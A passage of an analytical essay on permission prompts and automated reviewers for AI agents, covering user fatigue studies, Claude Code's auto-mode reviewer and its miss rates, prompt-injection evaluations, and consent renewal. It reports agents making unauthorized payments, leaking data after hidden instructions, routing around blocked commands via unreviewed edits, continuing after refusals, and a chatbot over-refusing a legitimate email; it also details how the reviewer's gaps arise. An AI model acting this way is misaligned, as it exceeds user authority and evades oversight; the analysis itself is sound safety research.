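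|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy greatly reduced mistakes by Sol, the older model, especially in spending. Astra made far fewer mistakes without the policy, so there were fewer to prevent, and the policy didn't reduce its data leaks. Even with the policy, 4.3% of Astra's runs in the spending tests ended in an unauthorized transaction. The tests were deliberately difficult, so everyday tasks should produce fewer, but a user would still be wise to have ordinary software enforce her $560 limit. OpenAI has since revised some of its alignment tests and reports Astra's results on the new versions separately.

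These figures don't measure how often a model asks unnecessary questions. A model that asked before every action would get a perfect score on the 2025 test, but users would find it very tiresome.

### What repeated prompts do to attention

People ignored permission requests long before they had AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites one of several studies on Android phones, in which Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Those screens appeared only once per app, far less often than a coding agent's prompts.

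Many users respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, some of which may be among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

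Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, which even a careful user would approve, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. To find out whether users read the prompts, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

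Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped just six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse over a session, which is plausible, but each tester saw only one planted command, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The early result matters more for design because about five in six people approved a clearly dangerous command even then, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Cutting the number of prompts would probably help, but it might not make people's answers to the remaining ones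 reliable.

The design works well for studying how people respond to an unexpected danger among routine requests. It works less well for studying how they protect their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk and may have assumed the test environment was disposable. The comparison is also one-sided, since it includes no harmless commands that the reviewer might have blocked by mistake.

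Anthropic had an interest in this result, as it did in its usage figures. It doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands, and choosing ones similar to those the reviewer was built to catch would have inflated the reviewer's score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that the reviewer was a better solution than constant approval requests. He also noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the study's weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of it.

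Attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The study divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from first to latest, and pooled the results. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code.

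The agents may have improved over those months, which would make approving more of their code sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They think habituation fits better because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. That seems suggestive at best, since better code also needs fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

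*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for signs that a reviewer's attention is fading, such as review times that drop while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. However, the time between a submission and its review can be a misleading measure of attention. In Yu and colleagues' data, it typically rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the work spent longer in a queue rather than because reviewers became more diligent.

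The same paper recommends moving reviewers between tasks and separating the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. A company could do both, but someone whose agent is booking her train can't do either, because she is the only reviewer and also the person who benefits.

### What developers weigh when asked

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked developers about their own habits, interviewing 18 practitioners and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's detailed questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

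Their answers support several of the triggers. Of the respondents, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access, although 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. An irreversibility trigger would not address this concern about sensitive data if reading were classed as harmless.

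These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited online, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence. The 47.7% who say they read carefully may well do so usually and still miss the one command in fifty that is dangerous.

Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study described fatigue, which the researchers see as a problem for permission systems that learn from a user's past answers. A user may approve requests repeatedly only because she is tired or has a deadline, and such a system could turn her worst decisions into standing permissions. The researchers also suggest that prompts should state whether the user can reverse an action and how.

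### What a prompt needs to show

A well-timed prompt can still fail if it doesn't show the danger. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants her agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so if the prompt shows only this step, she has no reason to refuse.

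The researchers compared four designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The "linked summary" in the table describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, and contains the same facts as the full log.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
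| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts in a linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information, but even with the best design they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. It is uncertain whether the summary worked better than the log, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Real prompts are also far less likely to be dangerous than the ones tested. A user who meets one bad request in a thousand may not keep spending half a minute reading each summary, so prompts this detailed are only practical if they are rare.

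### Where in a task to check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of user checks as a scheduling problem. If the user checks every step, she may as well do the task herself. If she checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants commonly checked the result and, if something was wrong, looked back for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work.

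Their model puts a time on each part of this pattern. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If *p*ₖ is the chance that the agent does step *k* correctly, the chance that nothing has gone wrong in between is

*P* = *p*ᵢ₊₁ × *p*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *p*ⱼ.

At 90% per step, ten steps all succeed only about 35% of the time. The expected time to finish the task is then

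*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P* × *T*(*j*) + Σ *q*ₘ × [diagnose + correct + redo + *T*(*m* − 1)].

Here *q*ₘ is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *T*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. Checking later means fewer confirmations but more steps to search and redo after an error. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that give the shortest expected time. In a five-step example where the agent is least reliable at the start, a user who has confirmed step 1 checks again after steps 2 and 3, and then not until step 5.

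Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents filling shopping carts, editing images and playing a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, a reduction of 13.54%. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors. The scheduled checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the work.

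This is decent evidence against leaving all the checking to the end. But the researchers didn't give participants a version that asked after every step, and six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error, which made checking more worthwhile than it would be with a reliable agent.

The model counts only time, so buying the wrong non-refundable ticket counts only as the seconds needed to book another. Its checks also come after the agent has acted, when it is too late to stop a payment or a message. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time and requiring a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For an irreversible action, that check would have to come before the agent acts.

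### Approving a plan or approving each step

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This may be because plans arrive less often and describe something people care about. The figures don't show that users are better at spotting danger in a plan, because someone may reject one to get a different design. But plans come early, and Zhou and colleagues found that catching early errors saved the most time.

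A plan leaves out what the agent learns later, such as the host's reply. It usually also omits exact arguments, so a user who approves "upload the report" hasn't necessarily approved the destination.

A single-step prompt can show the destination and the amount. The approval is meaningful only if the software then runs exactly what the user saw and asks again if the arguments change. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang showing that the action an agent executes can differ from the one the user approved. Even when the two match, the prompt may not show how the step combines with earlier ones, as with the auditor's file.

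Refusing one step also doesn't tell the agent what it may do instead. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. They might have meant "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any route", and a "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers recommend separate ways to refuse an action and to rule out a whole approach.

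The agent could combine the two kinds of approval on the work trip. It would read the invitation and calendar, then present a plan that included the non-refundable fare and the cancelled dinner. When the host moved the meeting, the agent would present a revised plan with the third night and its cost. The passport scan would need a separate prompt, and a "never" rule would stop the invoices. She would make three decisions instead of seven. None of these studies tested this combination, and a user could miss one bad item among several reasonable ones in a long revised plan.

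## Who may decide when the user is not asked?

Even an agent that times its questions well takes most of its steps without asking the user, so someone or something else has to decide whether those steps go ahead. Biobanks have long experience with this problem, because donors who give broad consent leave later decisions to a review body.

### Agreeing to a process

*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) argues that broad consent is not inferior to specific consent. People often let others choose for them without losing their freedom, for example by asking a friend to order for them at a restaurant. The diner doesn't know which dish will arrive, but her agreement can still be well informed if she knows how her friend will choose, which values will guide the choice and what it should achieve. In the same way, a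 donor can give informed consent to a governance process without hearing about each study, as long as she can withdraw on terms she knew when she joined.

Sheehan and colleagues also argue that researchers and the governance process should design the choices that donors receive. They think research is more like a flight, where passengers decide whether to board but not where the plane goes, than a sandwich shop, where customers choose the fillings. Their reasons are that research requires expertise and that future patients lose out if participants keep changing the terms.

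The delegation argument applies fairly well to AI agents, but the authority argument mostly doesn't. When a user arranges her own trip, the decisions are hers to make. Anthropic and OpenAI don't know better than she does whether a hotel should have her passport scan, and changing her mind doesn't harm future patients, as withdrawing from medical research might. An automated reviewer's authority over her trip has to come from her, so she needs to know roughly how it will decide.

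Broad consent also has critics. Barnes and colleagues describe the concern that donors who receive no details of later studies can't make decisions that fit their values. Several research groups have concluded that broad consent works best when biobanks keep telling donors how they are using the samples. Sheehan and colleagues also want donors to receive updates, but without being asked to make new choices.

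They expect a governance body to be expert and independent, to work openly, and to include representatives of patients and the public. An automated reviewer in a similar role would need to be independent of the agent and apply criteria that users can read. Someone would have to answer for its mistakes, and users would need a way to contest its decisions. Anthropic has described Claude Code's reviewer in enough detail to compare it with this standard.

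### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic's engineering account describes roughly the following sequence.

1. Before the agent reads a web page, file or other tool result, a separate check scans it for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that tells the agent to keep to the user's request.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, the user's own rules apply first, and read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review.
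3. Most other calls go to the reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
4. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it has no objection, the call runs.
5. If it objects, a second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning. It compares the action with the block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized.
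6. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval or, in an unattended run, ends the process.

The reviewer also checks tasks that the agent hands to a helper agent. The helper receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so an action the user never requested could look authorized.

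The default settings contain more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. At first, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but the user can add her company's services. An explicit enough request from the user can override many of these rules.

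Anthropic has since added fixed prohibitions, which it calls hard denies. For example, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic also gave the reviewer some facts it had lacked, such as whether a code upload's destination is public and whether a command might discard unsaved changes.

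### How it compares with a review body

The reviewer has some useful independence because the agent can't persuade it with a plausible explanation. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, and the reviewer described in its engineering account ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic introduced auto mode by writing that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". It also promotes the mode as a way to get more done with fewer interruptions, which gives it a commercial interest in a reviewer that approves actions.

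Users can print the full list of its default rules with a command, and they can edit those rules. They can't tell exactly what will happen from reading the rules, though, because a model has to interpret them in each case.

The user can appeal only when the reviewer blocks an action. She can then find out why and approve another try. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, she may learn of the mistake only from the damage.

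Accountability is the weakest point. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible, but it leaves the user with the consequences. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the technology company Gusto, who accepts this: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

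### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic measured the reviewer's mistakes on three sets of actions.

| Type of mistake | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real action that went too far (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

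The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but roughly triples the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic chose this tradeoff for the user, and a cautious user might have preferred more interruptions.

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 actions. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

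Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on skipping all checks but "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval. But most of the 1,053 paid testers accepted a planted dangerous command, which suggests that few people approve carefully.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged all of these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. It found serious harm without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

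Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged each kind of session, which weakens this comparison. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then about six in every 10,000 manual sessions and seven in every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

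The users also chose their own modes. Kunsman leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. If others do the same, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious damage. Auto mode may be safer for most users, but these figures can't show that it is.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report much worse results from what they describe as the first independent evaluation. They used 128 requests for software operations work, such as cleaning up old files. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which targets it covered, how far the effects might spread, or how risky the action was. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

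Part of the problem was that the reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Agents often used such edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable. Even among the actions it did examine, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

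Ji and colleagues say their results differ from Anthropic's because the workloads differed, and they don't consider the two contradictory. Their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and they published in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. Their results still fit Anthropic's finding that the reviewer usually recognizes the danger and then misjudges whether the user consented. A user who writes "sort out my trip to the meeting" should expect less protection from a reviewer than a user who states her limits.

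Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from recognizing old examples.

Anthropic then commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. With the checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%. Their reviewer therefore had almost nothing to catch, and the results don't show that it is better than Codex's.

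Codex's reviewer had more attacks to block, since 19.03% of them succeeded in full access mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

### Predicting the user's answer

Claude Code's reviewer judges whether an action is safe and authorized. A system can also try to predict how a particular user would answer if asked. Wu and colleagues did this with the data-sharing answers from their study.

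The model uses a language model, which receives the user's earlier decisions and details such as her age range and attitude to privacy. A second program recommends a decision based on what people with similar past decisions chose, much as a film service recommends films that similar viewers liked. When the program's confidence is high enough, the language model receives the recommendation too.

The higher of the model's two accuracy figures, 94.4%, covers only the 25.9% of tested decisions where its confidence was highest. If a system acted only on these predictions, the user would still have to answer nearly three-quarters of the requests.

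Even the overall figure of 85.1% is based only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total on average. The rest were "yes" or "no" with a request to ask again next time. The high-confidence predictions therefore cover very roughly one in nine of all the participants' answers.

The model was 66.9% accurate for users with no decision history, which is lower than the 69.3% a program would have scored if it approved every request, because 5,244 of the 7,563 scored decisions were "always". But that program would have shared everything people wanted to withhold, while the model wrongly shared 30.6% of it. The model's accuracy rose to 77.7% once it had a user's answers to one to four earlier queries.

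Accuracy also depended on the type of data. The model was always right about hobbies and interests, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most of its mistakes with sensitive data were refusals, and it withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them. On the work trip, such a refusal would delay the hotel booking but wouldn't lose any money. Oversharing was less common but more worrying. Across all types of data, the full model would have shared 15.2% of what participants said they never wanted to share.

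The model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it predicts a particular person's choices. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but it was right only 49.0% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and rarely in others.

A correct prediction may not protect the user either. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A perfect model of their behaviour would reproduce this mistake. It would also learn from approvals people gave when they were tired, a danger Salerno and colleagues raised in their study of developers.

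### Turning one answer into a rule

A system can also generalize from a single answer. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. One of its six "permission assistants", which Yan discusses, generalizes in this way, but its broader rules may not fit later cases.

In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails the user to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. Suppose the sender is her cousin and she tells the agent to reply. The system could conclude that it may send this cousin the reunion details, that it may send family news to relatives, or that it may answer anyone who asks about the reunion. All three rules fit her answer, and she may not have considered any of them. Generalizing from her answer is safer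 if the system proposes a narrow rule that she can see and delete.

Brigham and colleagues tested their six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design worked best in every case, and the results depended on realistic behaviour such as fatigue. Simulated users make it practical to compare many designs, but they can't show whether a real person would notice that a proposed rule was too broad.

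### Can a prediction replace an agreement?

Someone may be sure that his friend would lend him her car, but he still has to ask before he takes it. Similarly, if an agent shares a user's data because a model predicts she would agree, she hasn't given permission, even if the prediction is right.

A defender could reply, following Sheehan and colleagues, that a user can agree in advance to let the model judge for her. Wu and colleagues also assume that users can reject the assistant's decisions, and suggest sending them uncertain cases. This seems a good answer for low-risk data if the user chose the arrangement and understands roughly how it works.

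Predicting the user's decision is a poor solution for people who said "ask me next time", as participants did in more than half of their answers. They had asked to make the next decision themselves, and an accurate guess doesn't change that. The comparison with a friend in a restaurant is also imperfect, because a friend relies on what she knows about the person, while this model relies partly on what similar strangers chose.

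Michael and Roesner are more concerned about opacity. They argue that a permission system must be open about when and how it uses a model to make decisions. The Claude chatbot did not meet this requirement when it drafted an email without approval.

ChatGPT's hidden checks made its permissions stricter instead. It refused the researchers' request to send an email because the text imitated a common prompt injection. This was a safer mistake, but again something other than the user's setting determined the outcome.

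People's decisions are often opaque too, and a user who approves prompt after prompt might struggle to explain most of her answers. This is a fair objection to the view that manual approval is always better. It doesn't justify hiding the model's role as reviewer, because telling a user that a model approved an action wouldn't make the model less accurate.

One remedy could be adapted from "demonstrated consent", which Barnes and colleagues proposed for biobanks. Donors agree to specific fields of research and can then look up how researchers have used their samples and what the researchers plan to do next. Donors can change their choices but don't have to keep managing them. An agent could offer a similar record of what its reviewer allowed and which part of the user's request seemed to authorize it. It would come too late to stop a bad payment, but it would help the user decide whether to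 keep trusting the reviewer.

### When an employer sets the rules

At work, someone other than the person using the agent may have chosen the reviewer. Administrators can set the default mode and add prohibitions that, according to Anthropic, hold even when an employee requests the action. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

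Sheehan and colleagues' argument about authority is more convincing here than it is for a private trip. The company is responsible for its customers' records, so an employee who is willing to let an agent export them has no right to agree to it alone. She is more like the airline passenger, who accepts some conditions because other people's safety depends on them.

In Vorwerck's customer stories, companies and their engineers put additional limits around the reviewer. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a separate layer that restricts what they can do before auto mode decides anything. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't want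 Claude to act for him in a conversation.

Kai Zhou of Nuro started building his own version of auto mode before it was available. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person for review. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, but switches back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code.

These accounts come from satisfied customers whom the vendor chose, so they are better evidence of what companies do than of how well it works. They do show a sensible division of authority, in which employees can be stricter than the company's default. The same principle should apply to people outside the company. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a shared project's settings file can't switch on auto mode or bypassPermissions for whoever opens the project. Otherwise, a stranger who wrote the project could decide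 how much freedom the user's agent has.

Employees still have less choice than biobank donors, who lose little by refusing to take part. An employee may have to use the agent to do her job, and the messages it sends may carry her name. If the reviewer her company chose then allows a destructive command, she would be to blame under Kunsman's view of responsibility. It would be fairer to hold the employer responsible for the rules it imposed, and the employee only for the instructions she gave and the settings she was free to change.

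## How long should a standing permission last?

A standing permission usually lasts until someone removes it, and the CHRIS study suggests that few people go back to change their choices. An expiry date works even if the user forgets about the permission, because the permission either ends or the software asks whether she still wants it. But expiry dates also mean more requests for a user who may already be getting too many.

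### What can bring a permission to an end

Time is only one of several triggers that could make the agent that arranges the two-night work trip lose its permissions or have to ask for them again.

| When the permission ends or comes up for renewal | On the work trip | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | The agent loses access to the card after the trip | The software may not know the trip is over, and a refund query can arrive weeks later |
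| A fixed period has passed | The agent can read the calendar for 90 days | A permission she relies on daily expires along with one she has forgotten |
| Nobody has used it for a while | The agent loses rail booking after three months without a trip | An agent working in the background keeps its own permissions in use |
| Something has changed | The rail tool starts selling insurance, or she raises her budget | Frequent small changes bring frequent requests |

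Ending a permission when the task ends suits one-off errands best, since the permission is no longer needed. Products tend to end permissions with the session instead, but this is only a rough approximation, because some products, such as Claude Cowork, let users reopen an old session with its permissions intact.

Disuse is a poor signal if it is measured by tool calls. An agent that checks the inbox every hour keeps using its mail permission, even if the user forgot about the arrangement months ago. A disuse rule for agents would have to count what the user does, such as opening the agent or reading its reports.

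Most changes to an agent or its tools don't affect its standing permissions, but some do. If a tool gains the power to delete files, a permission given before that should not cover deletion. New model versions are harder to judge because their effect depends on the permission. Ordinary software can enforce a $200 limit on rail tickets whichever model is running, so there is little reason to ask about it again. Permission to "answer routine emails" depends on which emails the model classifies as routine, and a new model may classify them differently. If a company replaced its model four times a year and renewed every permission each time, a user with 40 permissions would get 160 requests a year from model changes alone.

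Designers also have to decide what happens when the user doesn't answer a renewal request. If the permission lapses, silence counts as refusal. This removes forgotten permissions, but also some that the user still needs and was too busy to renew. If the permission continues, the request is only a notice, because silence counts as agreement.

### Requests against forgotten permissions

Suppose a user has 40 standing permissions and each comes up for renewal every *T* days. She gets 40 × 365 / *T* requests a year. If she stops wanting a permission at a random point between renewals, it stays in force for another *T* / 2 days on average before the next request lets her end it.

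| Renewal every | Requests a year | Average survival of an unwanted permission | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 487 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 162 | 45 days | 90 days |
| 180 days | 81 | 90 days | 180 days |
| 365 days | 40 | 183 days | 365 days |

Halving the number of requests always doubles the average survival, so no period does well on both. The best choice depends on how costly each problem is. Let *c* be the cost of answering one request, *h* the harm from one day of an unwanted permission, and *λ* the chance that the user stops wanting a particular permission within a year. The yearly cost per permission is then roughly

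365*c* / *T* + *λhT* / 2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(730*c* / *λh*).

If she stops wanting one permission in ten each year, the best renewal period is 90 days when a day of unwanted permission is about as bad as answering one request, and a year when about 18 such days are as bad as one request. The best period is inversely proportional to the square root of *h*, so a permission 100 times as dangerous should have a period one-tenth as long. Nobody can measure *h* with much precision, but it surely differs between reading a train timetable and sending money, so a single renewal period for every permission is unlikely to be right.

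These figures hold only if the user reads each request and answers it correctly. If she has only a chance *q* of noticing an unwanted permission at each renewal, its average survival rises to *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2). When *q* is one in five, a permission renewed every 90 days lasts an average of 405 days after she stops wanting it, more than twice as long as under yearly renewal with full attention. Since people pay less attention as prompts multiply, a shorter period could protect them less.

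Putting all 40 permissions on one screen would cut the interruptions to about four a year. But she would still have 40 decisions to make each time, and a button that renews the whole list would be hard to resist.

### Ninety days in open banking

Open banking is probably the most useful real-world example. It lets customers give outside apps access to their bank accounts, so that a budgeting app, for example, can show several accounts together. European rules require banks to use strong customer authentication, which means checking identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a code sent to a phone.

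The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Final Report on the draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) describes an exemption the EBA introduced when it developed the rules in 2016. A bank could skip the check if the app accessed only the balance or recent transactions and no sensitive payment data. The customer still had to authenticate the first time and then at least every 90 days. The 90-day limit therefore began as a relaxation, to spare customers a full check at every access.

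App providers still found it a heavy burden. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*, one trade association told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that providers were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. If the same share left at each of four renewals in a year, only 13–41% would remain. The later losses were probably smaller, because the least interested customers would have left first. Credit Connect's *FCA to scrap 90-day open banking rule* (2021) puts the drop-off above 50%, even among highly engaged customers, but that figure is harder to trace. Providers also had a clear interest in getting the rule removed.

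Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. Some of the customers who left had presumably lost interest in the app, and for them the rule worked as intended. Others lost a service they wanted because they missed the message or gave up at the bank's login page. The attrition figure includes both groups, so it can't show whether 90 days was too short.

### Two ways of relaxing the rule

The old rule combined checking who was using the account with checking whether the customer still wanted to share the data. The FCA separated the two in November 2021. Under its *PS21/19* (2021), the bank no longer has to check the customer's identity every 90 days, and the app provider must instead reconfirm the customer's consent.

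This duty covers access that the customer doesn't actively request. Under the proposal, as summarized in the law firm Bird & Bird's *The FCA consults on changes to strong customer authentication*, providers could collect data this way up to four times a day but would have to reconfirm consent every 90 days. If the customer didn't reconfirm, the provider would have to disconnect and stop collecting. The firm's later briefing, *The FCA sets out final rule changes to its strong customer authentication*, reports that the FCA adopted its proposals with few modifications and that one answer may cover several accounts. A customer with accounts at four banks would have needed about 16 bank logins a year under the old rule, but now needs only about four confirmations in the app.

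The change took effect on 26 March 2022, although Open Banking, the body that maintains the UK standards, anticipated in its guidance *New SCA (Art 10A and Art 36(6)) changes* that some banks would not be ready. The guidance also states that customers can reconfirm only through the provider, not through the bank.

The weak point of the UK design is that the company asking the customer to renew benefits from a yes. The Financial Services Consumer Panel told the FCA that some friction is desirable to keep access secure, transparent and properly consented to. However, the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) reports that only three of 90 responses opposed ending the 90-day check, while two thought the change didn't go far enough. The FCA estimated that the change would cost firms about £3.3 million in one-off IT and project work. It didn't quantify the benefits because it knew of no data for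 predicting how many more customers would stay. The reform seems sensible, but it was based on argument and broad support rather than a measured comparison of the two kinds of renewal.

The EU kept the identity check but made it less frequent. After a consultation that drew more than 1,200 responses, the EBA extended the period between checks from 90 to 180 days. It also made the exemption mandatory for access through apps, because banks had applied it inconsistently. By the arithmetic above, customers are asked to verify their identity half as often, and an unwanted connection stays open for an average of 90 days instead of 45.

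The UK approach is more relevant because it checks whether a user still wants the app, and she can prove her identity without considering that. The EU approach protects better against a stranger holding her unlocked phone, who could press "continue" but would probably fail the bank's identity check. An agent with access to a payment card might need both kinds of renewal, at different intervals.

New EU payments law would also require banks to provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their open banking consents. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and that most provisions would apply from late 2028 or 2029. A dashboard makes permissions easier to end, but only for customers who visit it.

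### Australia, Android and macOS

Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, which covers banking and energy data, an individual's consent to share data lasts at most 12 months. The company must remind customers about every 90 days that the consent is still active, unless they have recently dealt with it themselves. The consent continues if customers don't answer these reminders, but once it expires the company has to obtain a new one. In 2023 the government let business customers choose periods of up to seven years, which makes sense for services a firm expects to keep, such as accounting software.

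Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has removed sensitive permissions, such as location and camera access, from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. Google began extending this to older versions in December 2021. The user doesn't have to answer a prompt, and she can exempt an app. If she opens an app again after losing interest in it for a while, it can request the permissions it needs. The design requires little attention because most of the people it affects aren't using the app. However, it doesn't remove location access from an app that someone uses every day but that no longer needs it.

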